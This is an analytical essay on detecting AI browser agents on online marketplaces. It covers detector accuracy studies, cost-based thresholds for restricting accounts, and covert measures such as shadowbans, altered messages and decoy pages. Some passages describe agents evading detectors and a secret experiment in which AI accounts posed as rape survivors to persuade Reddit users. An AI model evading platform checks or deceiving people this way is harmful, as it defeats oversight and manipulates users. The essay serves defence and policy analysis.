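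They scored the classifier by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly includes others. The score is an average over eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for people. Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82, behaviour alone 0.9994, and the two together 1.0. Most of the loss in the 0.82 came from confusing one agent with another, which matters little to a marketplace that only wants to know whether an agent is present.

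A more serious problem with the fingerprints is that a classifier could do well partly by recognising the laboratory's computers, because the agents that ran locally used those machines while the students used their own. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tested this on the same data. It measured the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen agent session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was 0.980 when the machines in the test also appeared in the training data, but 0.618 when none of them did. The reanalysis covered browser and connection details, not movement, so it does not affect the behavioural result.

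When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The classifier transferred worst to flight booking, perhaps because that task consists largely of filling in a form. With fingerprints added, the score stayed at 0.93 or above. A platform would do better to combine the two kinds of evidence and train on its own pages. It would also have to wait, because accuracy kept rising for about a minute with both kinds of evidence and for about three minutes with behaviour alone, and some purchases take less time than that.

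In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) asked how much a site can learn from a single request, without watching the visitor's behaviour. Between January and May 2026, they sent six agents to nine test sites, each with one or more common defences, including robots.txt, name filters, CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles that the visitor's machine must solve, and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence, but the combination of address, connection, request headers and browser fingerprint was enough to tell all six from people and from one another. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot.

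Common defences thus missed agents that could be identified from the available evidence. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with Cloudflare's free controls, which fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare listed Manus in its public directory of bots, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also distinguished six agent frameworks from people and crawlers by combining network and interaction traits.

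Part of the gap may arise because older detectors sort visitors only into people and bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* trained four detectors to make that distinction, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude drove a Chrome browser. The detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5%, 30.0% and 0% of the agent sessions as human. The researchers considered even the last detector brittle, because it relied on incidental clues such as missing scroll events. When they added a third class for agents and retrained, three types of detector caught every agent in ten runs each and misclassified between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions as bots.

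That is encouraging for a platform that can collect examples of agents to train on. But the test used only one AI model and one automation tool, and the bots were simulated. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, who moved a mouse but never typed or scrolled. Detection of agents remained perfect when the researchers removed the measures based on typing and scrolling, so it did not depend on that difference. However, the people were still doing a different task from the agents.

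In the same experiment, one detector that used a single signal caught 100% of agents by labelling every visitor an agent. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little without the share of people its product flags as agents.

*Proof-of-Agentness* set a harder test in one respect, because it tested its detectors on people and a shopping task that were not in the training data. All four detectors classified the human visits correctly, but they made mistakes in telling AI agents from ordinary scripts. Two of them labelled 46 and 47 of 360 script visits as agents, so a marketplace that used either one to admit agents and ban scripts would have let those scripts in.

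The paper also tested asking visitors to prove they were agents by answering a question about a report of roughly 800 words. Eight language models answered between 85% and 100% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. Passing is evidence that a language model is taking part, but a person with a few minutes could presumably pass too.

AgentShield is a detection system by Ali, Karim and colleagues (2026). *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* reports that its detectors flagged every agent session that used default settings (78 of 78 in one count and 61 of 61 in another) and none of 11 human sessions. Those 11 sessions came from six of AgentShield's authors.

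| Experiment | Agents | People for comparison | Agents taken for people | People taken for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, both kinds of evidence | Seven, 1,000 sessions each | 56 students, 546 sessions | None in the test fifth | None of about 110 test sessions |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six | The researchers' own machines | All six distinguishable | No sample of ordinary users |
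| *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, with an agent class | One, 1,025 sessions | Public recordings of CAPTCHA solving | None | 0.7% to 1.5% |
| *Proof-of-Agentness* | Three, 216 visits | 12 people, 72 visits | None | None of 24 test visits |
| AgentShield | Default agents, 78 and 61 sessions | Six of its authors, 11 sessions | None | None of 11 |

The last column matters most to honest users, and it has the least evidence behind it. A detector that wrongly flagged one human session in five would have about a 9% chance of getting through 11 human sessions without a mistake. One that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would get through 110 without a mistake about a third of the time. Both calculations treat the sessions as independent, but several came from the same person, so the evidence is even weaker. A platform with ten million human visits a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them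 at a rate of 1%, and where agents are rare, those mistakes could outnumber the agents it caught.

None of these comparisons involved people using a live platform as they normally would. The students and the participants in *Proof-of-Agentness* used their own devices, but they did set tasks on test sites.

### Who is likely to be flagged by mistake

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* acknowledges that its measurement of false positives, meaning people classed as agents, did not cover visitors with mobile browsers, privacy extensions or assistive tools. Wang and colleagues also say that undergraduates do not represent the full range of human behaviour. The error rates for such groups are therefore unknown, but the signals suggest who is at risk of being misclassified.

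A blind user may navigate a marketplace with a keyboard and a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. She may produce no pointer path, and the page may register a click with no movement before it when she activates a button. This resembles the best single clue to an agent in two of the experiments. A person who dictates messages may fill a text box a phrase at a time, and a password manager fills a login form all at once. A behavioural detector could mistake people who use these tools for agents, even though the tools are not the kind of automation the marketplace is concerned about.

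Privacy tools create a similar difficulty for fingerprints. They may hide or change the fonts, time zone or screen size that a browser reports, so that browsers are harder to tell apart. Skyvern also reported a time zone and screen size that did not match the machine it ran on. A detector that treats a mismatch as proof of an agent may flag some people who use privacy tools as well as Skyvern. Network reputation puts anyone behind a shared address at risk of being flagged, regardless of their own conduct.

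People who write in a second language may draft a message in a translation program and paste it in. Three of the seven agents also pasted their text, and a detector that judged wording might react to the translation program's phrasing. Any rule based on volume puts very active users at risk, such as the camera dealer who uses a saved question for his job.

A platform could recruit screen-reader users, people with privacy extensions and its busiest sellers, run the detector on their sessions without acting on the results, and publish an error rate for each group. Until it does, an overall error rate of 1% is no assurance to blind customers, because the rate for them might be 1% or 40%.

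### A shopper's agent and a fraudster's can look the same

Even a perfect detector of AI agents would not enable a marketplace to separate genuine buyers from scalpers. Google Cloud compares two sales of a sought-after product. In one, 10,000 customers each send an agent to buy one item. In the other, a single scalper sends 10,000 agents to buy the whole stock. Google Cloud says that traditional security systems would treat both as the same attack. Blocking the agents on this evidence would turn away genuine customers in the first case, while allowing them could let the scalper buy everything in the second.

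The experiments did not try to tell malicious agents from legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues set out to detect agents regardless of intent, and the agents in their study were all doing harmless errands. *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, a trade-magazine article from ASIS, reports that legitimate and malicious agents have identical technical characteristics. This is plausible if it means that a product looks the same whoever uses it. Comet, for example, moves the pointer in the same way for a shopper and for a thief who has her password. But Wang and colleagues could tell seven products apart, so the claim is too strong if it means that all agents look alike.

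Evidence about the principal is more useful here. In Google's example, the shop could check whether the orders go to 10,000 addresses or to one warehouse, and whether the accounts existed before the sale was announced. This evidence is also fallible, because a scalper can spread orders over many accounts and cards, but it is relevant to the harm. Detecting the software can still help the shop decide which orders to examine first.

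### Why accuracy falls on a live platform

The experiments tested specific versions of specific agents, and agents change over time. Wang and colleagues kept the two open-source agents at fixed versions but could not do this for the commercial ones, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during data collection. Behaviour can also change with the task. Claude for Chrome filled in text boxes in one step when booking and shopping, but used separate keystrokes in the forum task, whose instructions asked for typing.

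An entirely new agent is harder still to identify. The classifier that Wang and colleagues built can only label a visitor as a person or as one of the seven agents, so it can't name a new one. It might still recognise the new agent as software, since all seven moved so differently from people. Major products change every few months, so a platform would need to collect new examples and retrain the classifier about as often. A detector bought in January may be a good deal worse by June without the platform noticing, because the agents it misses don't appear in its reports.

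No single label is correct for an account that a person and an agent take turns using. In the experiments, each session belonged entirely to a person or to an agent, but a real shopper may log in by hand, ask her agent to search for cameras, read the results herself, let the agent write to three sellers, and then make the payment herself. If the detector averages over the whole visit, her pointer movements weaken the evidence of the agent. Judging shorter stretches gives the detector less data, and the agent may finish its part before the detector becomes accurate.

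A purchase may also look human when an agent chose the product, because some agents hand control back at checkout and the user presses the last button. Classifying the whole account causes the opposite mistake. If the marketplace marks the shopper as an agent because of one search on Tuesday, it will misjudge the message she types on Wednesday. It would make more sense to attach the finding to specific actions, such as three particular messages, and to let it expire. That also fits rules that permit agents to do some things and not others.

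The third reason is that some operators adapt. Once a platform uses a signal to block agents, anyone who profits from getting through has a reason to change that signal. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* found that AgentShield's detectors caught every default agent but did not flag one that the researchers had built to avoid detection. Disguise doesn't always work. Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth features made agents more conspicuous, and defenders can look for new signals. But a test on unmodified products measures accuracy only against operators who aren't trying to hide.

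Operators who leave their agents unmodified are mostly honest. A shopper installs an agent and uses it as it comes, but a fraudster loses money every time his is blocked, so he will keep altering it until it gets through. A detector that does well against ordinary products can therefore catch mainly delegated agents, and the platform may mistake its long list of blocked accounts for evidence that fraud is under control.

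## Set the threshold by the cost of each mistake

Any detector will make mistakes, but a marketplace can choose which kind is more common. If it acts on weak suspicion, it restricts more honest accounts, and if it waits for strong evidence, it lets more fraud through. Douek (2021) similarly argues in *Governing Online Speech* that content moderation at scale always involves error, so the questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Decision theory helps with the second question by assigning a value to the harm each mistake causes.

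### One threshold for two actions

Suppose the marketplace can only restrict an account or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that the account is abusive, given everything the marketplace knows about it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (restricting an honest account) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (leaving an abusive account alone).

Restricting the account is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

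(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, or equivalently p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold by minimizing expected cost. If wrongly restricting a shopper costs 1 and missing a fraudster costs 9, the marketplace should restrict a shopper when the probability of fraud is above 10%. If the costs are reversed, the threshold is 90%. The usual default of 50% is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

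Following the rule can mean acting against the more likely explanation. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Similarly, doctors may treat a patient for malaria when the disease is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

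Costs need not be in money, but they must all be measured from the same starting point. Elkan criticises the cost table in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal. A marketplace would make a similar mistake if it counted a lost sale as a cost of blocking a shopper and also counted that sale as a benefit of admitting her.

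The marketplace also has to decide whose costs to count. A scam may cost it nothing if the seller bears the loss, and wrongly blocking a shopper may cost it only a small fee. If it counted only its own losses when setting the threshold, it would leave out most of the harm from both kinds of mistake.

### A good detector of agents can be a poor detector of abuse

The formula uses the probability that a flagged account is abusive, but vendors usually report the probability that their product flags a given kind of account, such as an abusive one. Confusing the two is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber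 the sick.

Axelsson imagines a small computer network with two break-ins a day among 100,000 recorded events. Even if the detector caught every break-in, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. The person on duty would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Agents add a further difficulty. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000,000 accounts, and its automation detector flags 95% of agents and 1% of people. For simplicity, assume all the people are honest.

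| Class | Accounts | Flagged | Share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| Delegated agents | 80,000 | 76,000 | 73% |
| Abusive agents | 20,000 | 19,000 | 18% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 104,000 | 100% |

Of the accounts this detector flags, 91% belong to agents but 82% are honest, so it detects automation well and abuse poorly. A flag raises the probability of abuse from 2% to 18% only because the detector filters out most of the people. It doesn't distinguish abusive agents from honest ones, so a fifth of the agents are abusive both before and after flagging. Fewer false alarms would solve the problem in Axelsson's network, but here even a detector that never flagged a person would raise the figure only from 18% to 20%.

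A detector trained to recognise abuse directly would do better, but the marketplace would still have to correct its scores for the base rate. Suppose half the accounts in the training data were abusive, and the detector gives an account a 90% probability of abuse, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of the marketplace's accounts are abusive, it must multiply those odds by 2/98, which lowers the probability to about 16%. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction. The formula assumes that abusive and honest accounts each look the same on the live site as they did in training, which is doubtful once fraudsters adapt.

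### Three classes and three responses

The same principle applies when there are more classes and more possible responses. For each response, the marketplace multiplies the probability of each class by the loss from using that response on an account of that class, then adds up the results. It chooses the response with the lowest total. The losses below are also invented, and are in arbitrary units where 100 is the harm done by an abusive account that nobody stops.

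| Response | Abusive agent | Delegated agent | Person | Expected loss per flagged account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Covert restriction | 10 | 40 | 60 | 36.3 |
| Open check | 20 | 5 | 3 | 7.6 |

For the open check, the sum is (19,000 × 20 + 76,000 × 5 + 9,000 × 3) / 104,000, or about 7.6. Covert restriction stops more abuse than the check does, but it comes out twice as bad as doing nothing because four in five of the accounts it restricts are honest. Only about one in 900 of the 896,000 unflagged accounts is abusive, so doing nothing is best for them. The same calculation gives 0.1 per account for doing nothing and 3.0 for a check.

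Leaving people out of the calculation gives simple thresholds. If q is the share of flagged agents that are abusive, covert restriction costs 10q + 40(1 − q) and the open check costs 20q + 5(1 − q). Covert restriction has the lower cost only when q exceeds 35/45, or about 78%, and in the example q is 20%. The open check is worth making once q exceeds about 6%.

The ranking depends on the losses, and nobody has measured them. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

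| What changes | Do nothing | Covert restriction | Open check | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse does a fifth of the harm | 3.7 | 34.8 | 4.6 | Do nothing |
| Abuse does 20 times the harm | 365.4 | 71.0 | 77.0 | Covert restriction |
| Nine in ten abusive accounts pass the check | 18.3 | 36.3 | 20.4 | Do nothing |
| The check costs a delegated agent 25 rather than 5 | 18.3 | 36.3 | 22.2 | Do nothing |
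| Covert restriction does a tenth of the harm to honest accounts | 18.3 | 5.3 | 7.6 | Covert restriction |
| 19 in 20 flagged agents are abusive | 86.8 | 15.7 | 17.8 | Covert restriction |

The check can quite easily stop being the best option if abusers can pass it or if it breaks honest agents. Covert restriction becomes the best option only under more extreme conditions, and the table lists three. Two of them, a large increase in harm and a flood of abusive accounts, can both happen during an attack. The third, that hiding an honest user's messages becomes nearly harmless, seems less likely.

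An announced restriction would need its own row. If it stopped as much abuse as a covert one and let honest owners get it lifted, it would be better in every case. Secrecy is therefore justified only if abusers who know about a restriction will get around it.

### What a check is worth

Under the rule so far, the marketplace always acts on its best estimate, but sometimes it should put off judging an account. Machine-learning researchers call this a reject option, meaning that the classifier can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version, Chow's rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, where c is less than one half, the classifier should answer only when its most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it would call an account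 abusive if the probability of abuse is above 80%, call it honest if that probability is below 20%, and otherwise decline. Applying the rule doesn't require an exact probability, only which side of each threshold it falls on.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline to classify a case. The case may be ambiguous, meaning that members of different classes look alike on the available evidence, or novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. A shopper and a fraudster who use the same commercial agent are an ambiguous case. More recordings of that agent won't separate them, so the marketplace needs other evidence, such as payment history or an answer from the owner. An agent released last week is a novel case, which new training examples may well resolve.

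Declining only helps if something useful happens next. Hendrickx and colleagues mention passing the case to a human expert, which saves time when few cases need one. At five minutes each, reviewing all 104,000 flagged accounts would take nearly 8,700 hours. Getting more evidence through an open check takes less work.

Medicine has a standard analysis of this choice. A doctor who can only treat or not treat needs one threshold for the probability of disease. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer showed that there are two thresholds when a test is available. The doctor rules the disease out without testing below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. The same pattern holds for the marketplace. Without a check, and again leaving people aside, it should switch from doing nothing to covert restriction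 when 31% of flagged agents are abusive. With a check available, checking is best when that share is between 6% and 78%.

The benefit of a check comes from its result, because the prompt itself only causes trouble. In the example, an honest owner who completes the check loses 1, and one who fails and has her messages held loses 41. If 90% of delegated agents' owners complete it, their average loss is the 5 in the table, and if 95% of people do, theirs is the 3. One in five abusive accounts also completes the check and then does 100 in harm, so the average loss from abusive accounts is 20.

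If the marketplace asked for the check and then ignored the result, it would lose 19.1 per flagged account, slightly more than if it had done nothing. Acting on the result cuts the loss to 7.6, so the information is worth about 11.5 per account.

Under 5% of the 80,750 accounts that completed the check are abusive, so the marketplace can leave that group alone. Of the 23,250 that did not complete it, 65% are abusive, which is enough to keep holding their messages. But closing them all would be a bad mistake, because more than 8,000 are honest. Human reviewers could look at this much smaller group in about 1,900 hours.

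According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. A passkey prompt may not meet that standard. A fraudster sitting beside his agent can touch a fingerprint reader as easily as a shopper can, so the prompt mainly catches people running many accounts unattended. A failed test can also be ambiguous. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) found that users who couldn't solve a puzzle on the first try often abandoned the page. A marketplace that treated everyone who left as a fraudster would wrongly flag shoppers who were only frustrated.

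*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same kind of loss table to robots that take spoken-style instructions through a language model. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can carry it out, ask a question or refuse. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, refusing a clear one has a loss of 4, and asking about a clear one has a loss of 1. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts when it is at least about 95% sure that the instruction is clear, refuses below 40%, and asks in between. It can ask only one question before it has to act or refuse.

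In tests on household instructions, Derner's method had an average loss of 0.28. The average was 0.57 to 0.83 for an unguarded agent and for models prompted to decide, whether or not they were told the penalty for each mistake. Derner's method carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new settings, its loss was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons, but it was never significantly higher.

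A simpler version estimated its confidence only from a vote among ten sampled answers, and it did worse. The vote was often unanimous, so many different instructions got the same confidence, and with two of the six model set-ups the robot never carried out a clear instruction. A yes-or-no flag creates a similar problem for the marketplace, because all 104,000 accounts get the same 18% probability and therefore the same response. To treat them differently, the marketplace needs a graded score that uses other evidence, such as the account's age or the requests in its messages.

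### Reversible steps for the middle range

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls for graduated responses that suit the context, instead of simply blocking or allowing agents. The loss table shows why this makes sense. A mistake that the marketplace can reverse does harm only until it is corrected, whereas an owner whose account is closed may lose her ratings permanently.

The marketplace could cap the camera account that wrote to 35 sellers at ten messages an hour, tell the owner why, and ask her to confirm the messages. If she did, it would lift the cap. If she didn't reply and two sellers reported requests for payment off the site, it would stop the messages. The marketplace would have more evidence for each decision than for the one before, and would make the decision that could do the most harm if mistaken last.

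A step is reversible in practice only if something causes the marketplace to reverse it. A one-day cap expires automatically, and an announced hold gives the owner a reason to complain, which a covert restriction does not. The harm from repeated mild steps also adds up. A shopper who has to confirm six times in one evening that she is present has lost more than the table allows for a single check.

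A platform can respond to a suspected agent without restricting it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) looks for unapproved agents on company computers, where the concern is usually unauthorised software rather than malicious employees. In the paper's test, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every program that acted like an agent but was connected to a service without AI. The paper's own detector also checked which service a program was using, and flagged none of these programs. Even so, it never blocks anything and only shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it. A marketplace could do the same for an account that may be breaking its rule on agents but has harmed nobody.

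Refusing honest agents also encourages their operators to disguise them, and a table of losses per account omits this harm. When Chen and colleagues sent requests under AI agents' names from a university network, 61% of the refusals disappeared once the same software used Chrome's name instead.

### Payments, posts, messages and elections

The same probability of abuse can justify different responses in different parts of a platform, because the losses differ.

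For payments, the harm depends on the amount. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. Payments also suit an open check, since a buyer can usually wait a minute to confirm one, while a seller may never recover a camera after posting it.

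The harm from a public post grows with its audience, but so does the number of people who can report it. A platform can often leave up a post it is unsure about, with a label, while it looks for more evidence. If it wrongly hides the post, the author loses readers, who miss what the post said. That matters more for a fire warning than for a joke, and a post restored a week later may no longer be useful.

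Few people see a private message, so a fraudulent one can cost its recipient her savings before anybody reports it. This is a reason to act early. But when the platform wrongly withholds an honest message, the recipient doesn't know it was sent, and the sender assumes the recipient isn't interested. A warning to the recipient or an announced delay would reduce the harm from fraud without hiding honest messages.

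An election campaign makes the calculation harder because the harm comes from many accounts acting together. Five thousand accounts that each post twice a day may do little harm individually but much more as a group, so the platform has to estimate the harm from the whole group. The date of the vote also makes mild steps harder to reverse. Removing a false story doesn't help people who have already voted, and a genuine campaigner whose account is restored after the vote has missed the chance to campaign.

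It is also easy to mistake political users for bots. *#DebateNight* (2018), a study of Twitter during a 2016 US presidential debate, checked 100 accounts that scored above 0.5 on a scale of how bot-like they were. The researchers found several people among them and raised the threshold to 0.6. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as malicious social bots. They found no malicious social bots, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to people. Both studies predate today's agents and can't show how common automated campaigns are now, but they show why a platform should want evidence of coordination or deception before it silences political accounts, even when the stakes are high.

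### Can losses to different people be added up?

The method adds together different people's losses, and some philosophers think this is wrong. In the example, nearly 77,000 honest owners complete the check and lose 1 each, which adds up to the same loss as about 770 abusive accounts that nobody stops. If each owner loses a minute and some of the abusive accounts empty people's savings, many would deny that the minutes could ever add up to as great a loss.

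Refusing to add losses at all is also a problem, because it gives no weight to whether a scam ruins one person or a thousand. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle position. Many people think we should save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve explains both judgements with a principle called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". As Hart puts the general idea, a claim counts only if it is close enough in size to the claim it competes with.

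On this view, the marketplace should ignore the lost minutes when it weighs the check against serious fraud, which strengthens the case for the check. But the view also protects people whom the check harms. Suppose a mandatory face scan would save each of ten million customers six seconds compared with a passkey, but would lock 100 disabled sellers out of their income. Simply adding up the saved time, more than 16,000 hours, might favour the scan. Under the relevance principle, those seconds don't count against a livelihood.

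The principle has trouble with three or more options. Suppose the marketplace can prevent only one of three harms: one seller losing her livelihood, 100 people losing a month's income, or 100,000 people losing a day's pay. A month's income may be close enough to a livelihood for the 100 to outweigh the one, and a day's pay close enough to a month's income for the 100,000 to outweigh the 100. But a day's pay may be too small to count against a livelihood, so the one seller outweighs the 100,000 and each option loses to another. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera 2017) argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with such cycles fails. *The relevance view* (Mann) defends the approach against Patrick Tomlin's related charge of inconsistency.

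Another reply is to still add up everyone's losses, but give extra weight to those of people who are already badly off. That would favour the disabled sellers, though enough saved seconds could still outweigh their losses.

A platform can avoid part of the dispute by asking whether it can justify a policy to each user separately. Before anyone knows who will be flagged or defrauded, almost every user could accept, for her own sake, a small chance of a minute's trouble in exchange for a lower risk of losing money. This reasoning supports a passkey prompt that nearly everyone can complete, but not a face scan for a blind seller who already knows she can't complete it, because her loss is close to certain. So before the marketplace relies on the total, it needs to know who makes up the 8,000 honest owners who fail its check. If most of them missed a notification, a reminder may be enough, but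 if many use screen readers, they need another way to pass before the check goes live.

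## Act without telling the account: shadowbans, degraded messages and decoys

In the loss table, covert restriction was worse than doing nothing because most of the accounts it hid were honest. A platform that uses it anyway is relying on secrecy to stop abusive operators from working around the restriction. The success of this approach depends on who can detect the restriction, which differs between hiding posts, interfering with messages and serving false pages.

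### Shadowbans

A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people while letting the account carry on as usual. Reddit's version showed a user's posts and profile page only to that user, and only while she was logged in, according to The Next Web's *Reddit replaces shadowbans with suspensions to punish spammers and trolls* (2015). The idea predates Reddit's use of it. Michael Pryor, a co-founder of the company that made the project-management program FogBugz, described making posts invisible to everyone but their author, so that troublesome users "get silenced and eventually just go away". His description is one of the earliest in Hojati and Nault's *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* (2025).

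In milder forms of shadowbanning, a platform can stop recommending a post but leave it searchable, or stop a hashtag from leading to it (*The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, Blog of the APA, 2025). Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, argues that such reductions are a kind of content moderation, although platforms usually leave recommendation to different teams. The staff who handle bans and complaints may therefore never learn of a demotion.

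Twitter used at least four forms of shadowban. It could leave an account out of search suggestions, hide its tweets from search results, make its replies invisible to others, or put them behind a "show more replies" button. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly checked about 25,000 US accounts for these restrictions in 2020 and 2021. Their paper, *Silenced on social media* (2023), found that shadowbans were fairly rare, but more likely for accounts with bot-like behaviour and less likely for verified accounts. A later summary of the audit, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), reports that 6.2% of accounts had at least one shadowban.

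A platform would want that pattern if bot-like accounts were bots, but some of the hidden accounts may have belonged to people who tweeted a lot. Gallwitz and Kreil found that most of the "bots" they inspected clearly belonged to people. The rules also changed without notice. Hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with shadowbans in 2020 but not in 2021.

A covert measure can spread beyond its original targets, as Reddit's shadowban did. Reddit's administrators built it for spammers, but they had no other way to ban a whole account, so they used it on other people too, according to the games site TechRaptor. Those users got no notice and had to work out whom to ask for help. In November 2015, Reddit introduced suspensions for people who weren't spammers. A suspended user receives a message giving the reason and the duration, and can appeal by replying to it. Reddit did not automatically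 lift existing shadowbans, so a person it had hidden by mistake could stay hidden.

In a more recent case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly entered dozens of AI accounts in debates on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where some posed as rape survivors or trauma counsellors. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a forum post that draws partly on press reports. Yet Reddit's chief lawyer said the company learned of the experiment only after it had ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. If both reports are right, the shadowbans didn't lead anyone at Reddit to ask what the hidden accounts had in common. The other 13 escaped the filters, and Reddit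 banned them all only after it learned of the study.

### Delayed, dropped and altered messages

Degrading an account's private messages is roughly like shadowbanning its public posts. If the marketplace suspects the camera account that wrote to 35 sellers, it could hold each message for six hours, deliver only some of them, or change their wording. Every message would still appear as sent in the account.

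Platforms already do similar things to notices and advertisements. Hojati and Nault describe Craigslist advertisers who received a confirmation email and could see their advertisement in their own account, although it never appeared in public. A trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, withheld emails and alerts about posts that a classifier had scored as offensive (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). How often platforms interfere with private messages from suspected agents is unknown.

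Delaying messages does the least damage, but an agent that gets no answer may write again or contact more sellers, producing more of the behaviour that made the platform suspicious. A seller may then receive the same question three times in one evening. Dropping messages has the same effect on a persistent agent, while a less persistent one reports that nobody is interested.

Altering a message is worse than withholding it, because the recipient reads words that the sender never wrote. Suppose a shopper's agent offers $420 for a camera on condition that the lens is included, and the marketplace deletes the condition as suspected spam. The seller accepts $420 for the camera alone. Both have acted honestly, but each has reason to think the other is cheating. The platform could try to prevent fraud without creating a false agreement by withholding the whole message or attaching a warning to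 it.

### Decoy pages and slow-loading traps

Cloudflare introduced the best-known decoy for AI crawlers in March 2025, in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth*. On websites that opt in, Cloudflare responds to what it considers inappropriate bot activity by deploying a set of linked pages written by AI. According to TechRound, the text is plausible writing on scientific topics unrelated to the site, so the crawler spends computing power collecting useless material.

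Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation, last updated in August 2026, says that the tool adds links that people can't see and that crawlers won't follow if they obey the nofollow tag. Cloudflare also uses the links to detect bots, reasoning that a visitor who keeps following them is almost certainly software. PC Gamer's *No real human would go four links deep into a maze* takes its title from this reasoning.

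A tarpit is a trap that loads slowly to waste the visitor's time. heise online's *AI labyrinth to ward off unwanted bots* mentions one example, Nepenthes, a maze of endless pages that a developer released two months before AI Labyrinth. A crawler can escape by giving up on slow pages or limiting how many pages it fetches from one site, but it wastes resources until its operator notices the problem and sets one of these limits.

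Both traps suit software that collects everything it can reach. They are less suitable for sorting AI agents, because going four links deep shows that a visitor is software but not that it is abusive. An agent that reads a page's code rather than its appearance might find the hidden links, and a user may have asked it to follow up every source. The nofollow tag helps only if the developer programmed the agent to obey it.

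Security researchers have built decoys specifically for AI intruders. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques that exploit the weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory. Some disguise valuable files, others keep the agent in loops, and others plant honey-tokens, which are false records that expose anyone who uses them. The researchers tested the defences on 11 practice machines of the kind used in hacking competitions, and the defences protected all 11.

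The result is impressive, but the setting made deception easy. Nobody had an honest reason to break into those machines, so a defender could mislead every visitor without harming a customer. A marketplace can keep the harm to customers low if it chooses its decoys carefully. A shopper's agent has no reason to try an administrator's password that it found in a hidden file, so a false password would expose mainly intruders. But an invented camera listing would attract the agents that shoppers had sent to find cameras.

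### The case for secrecy

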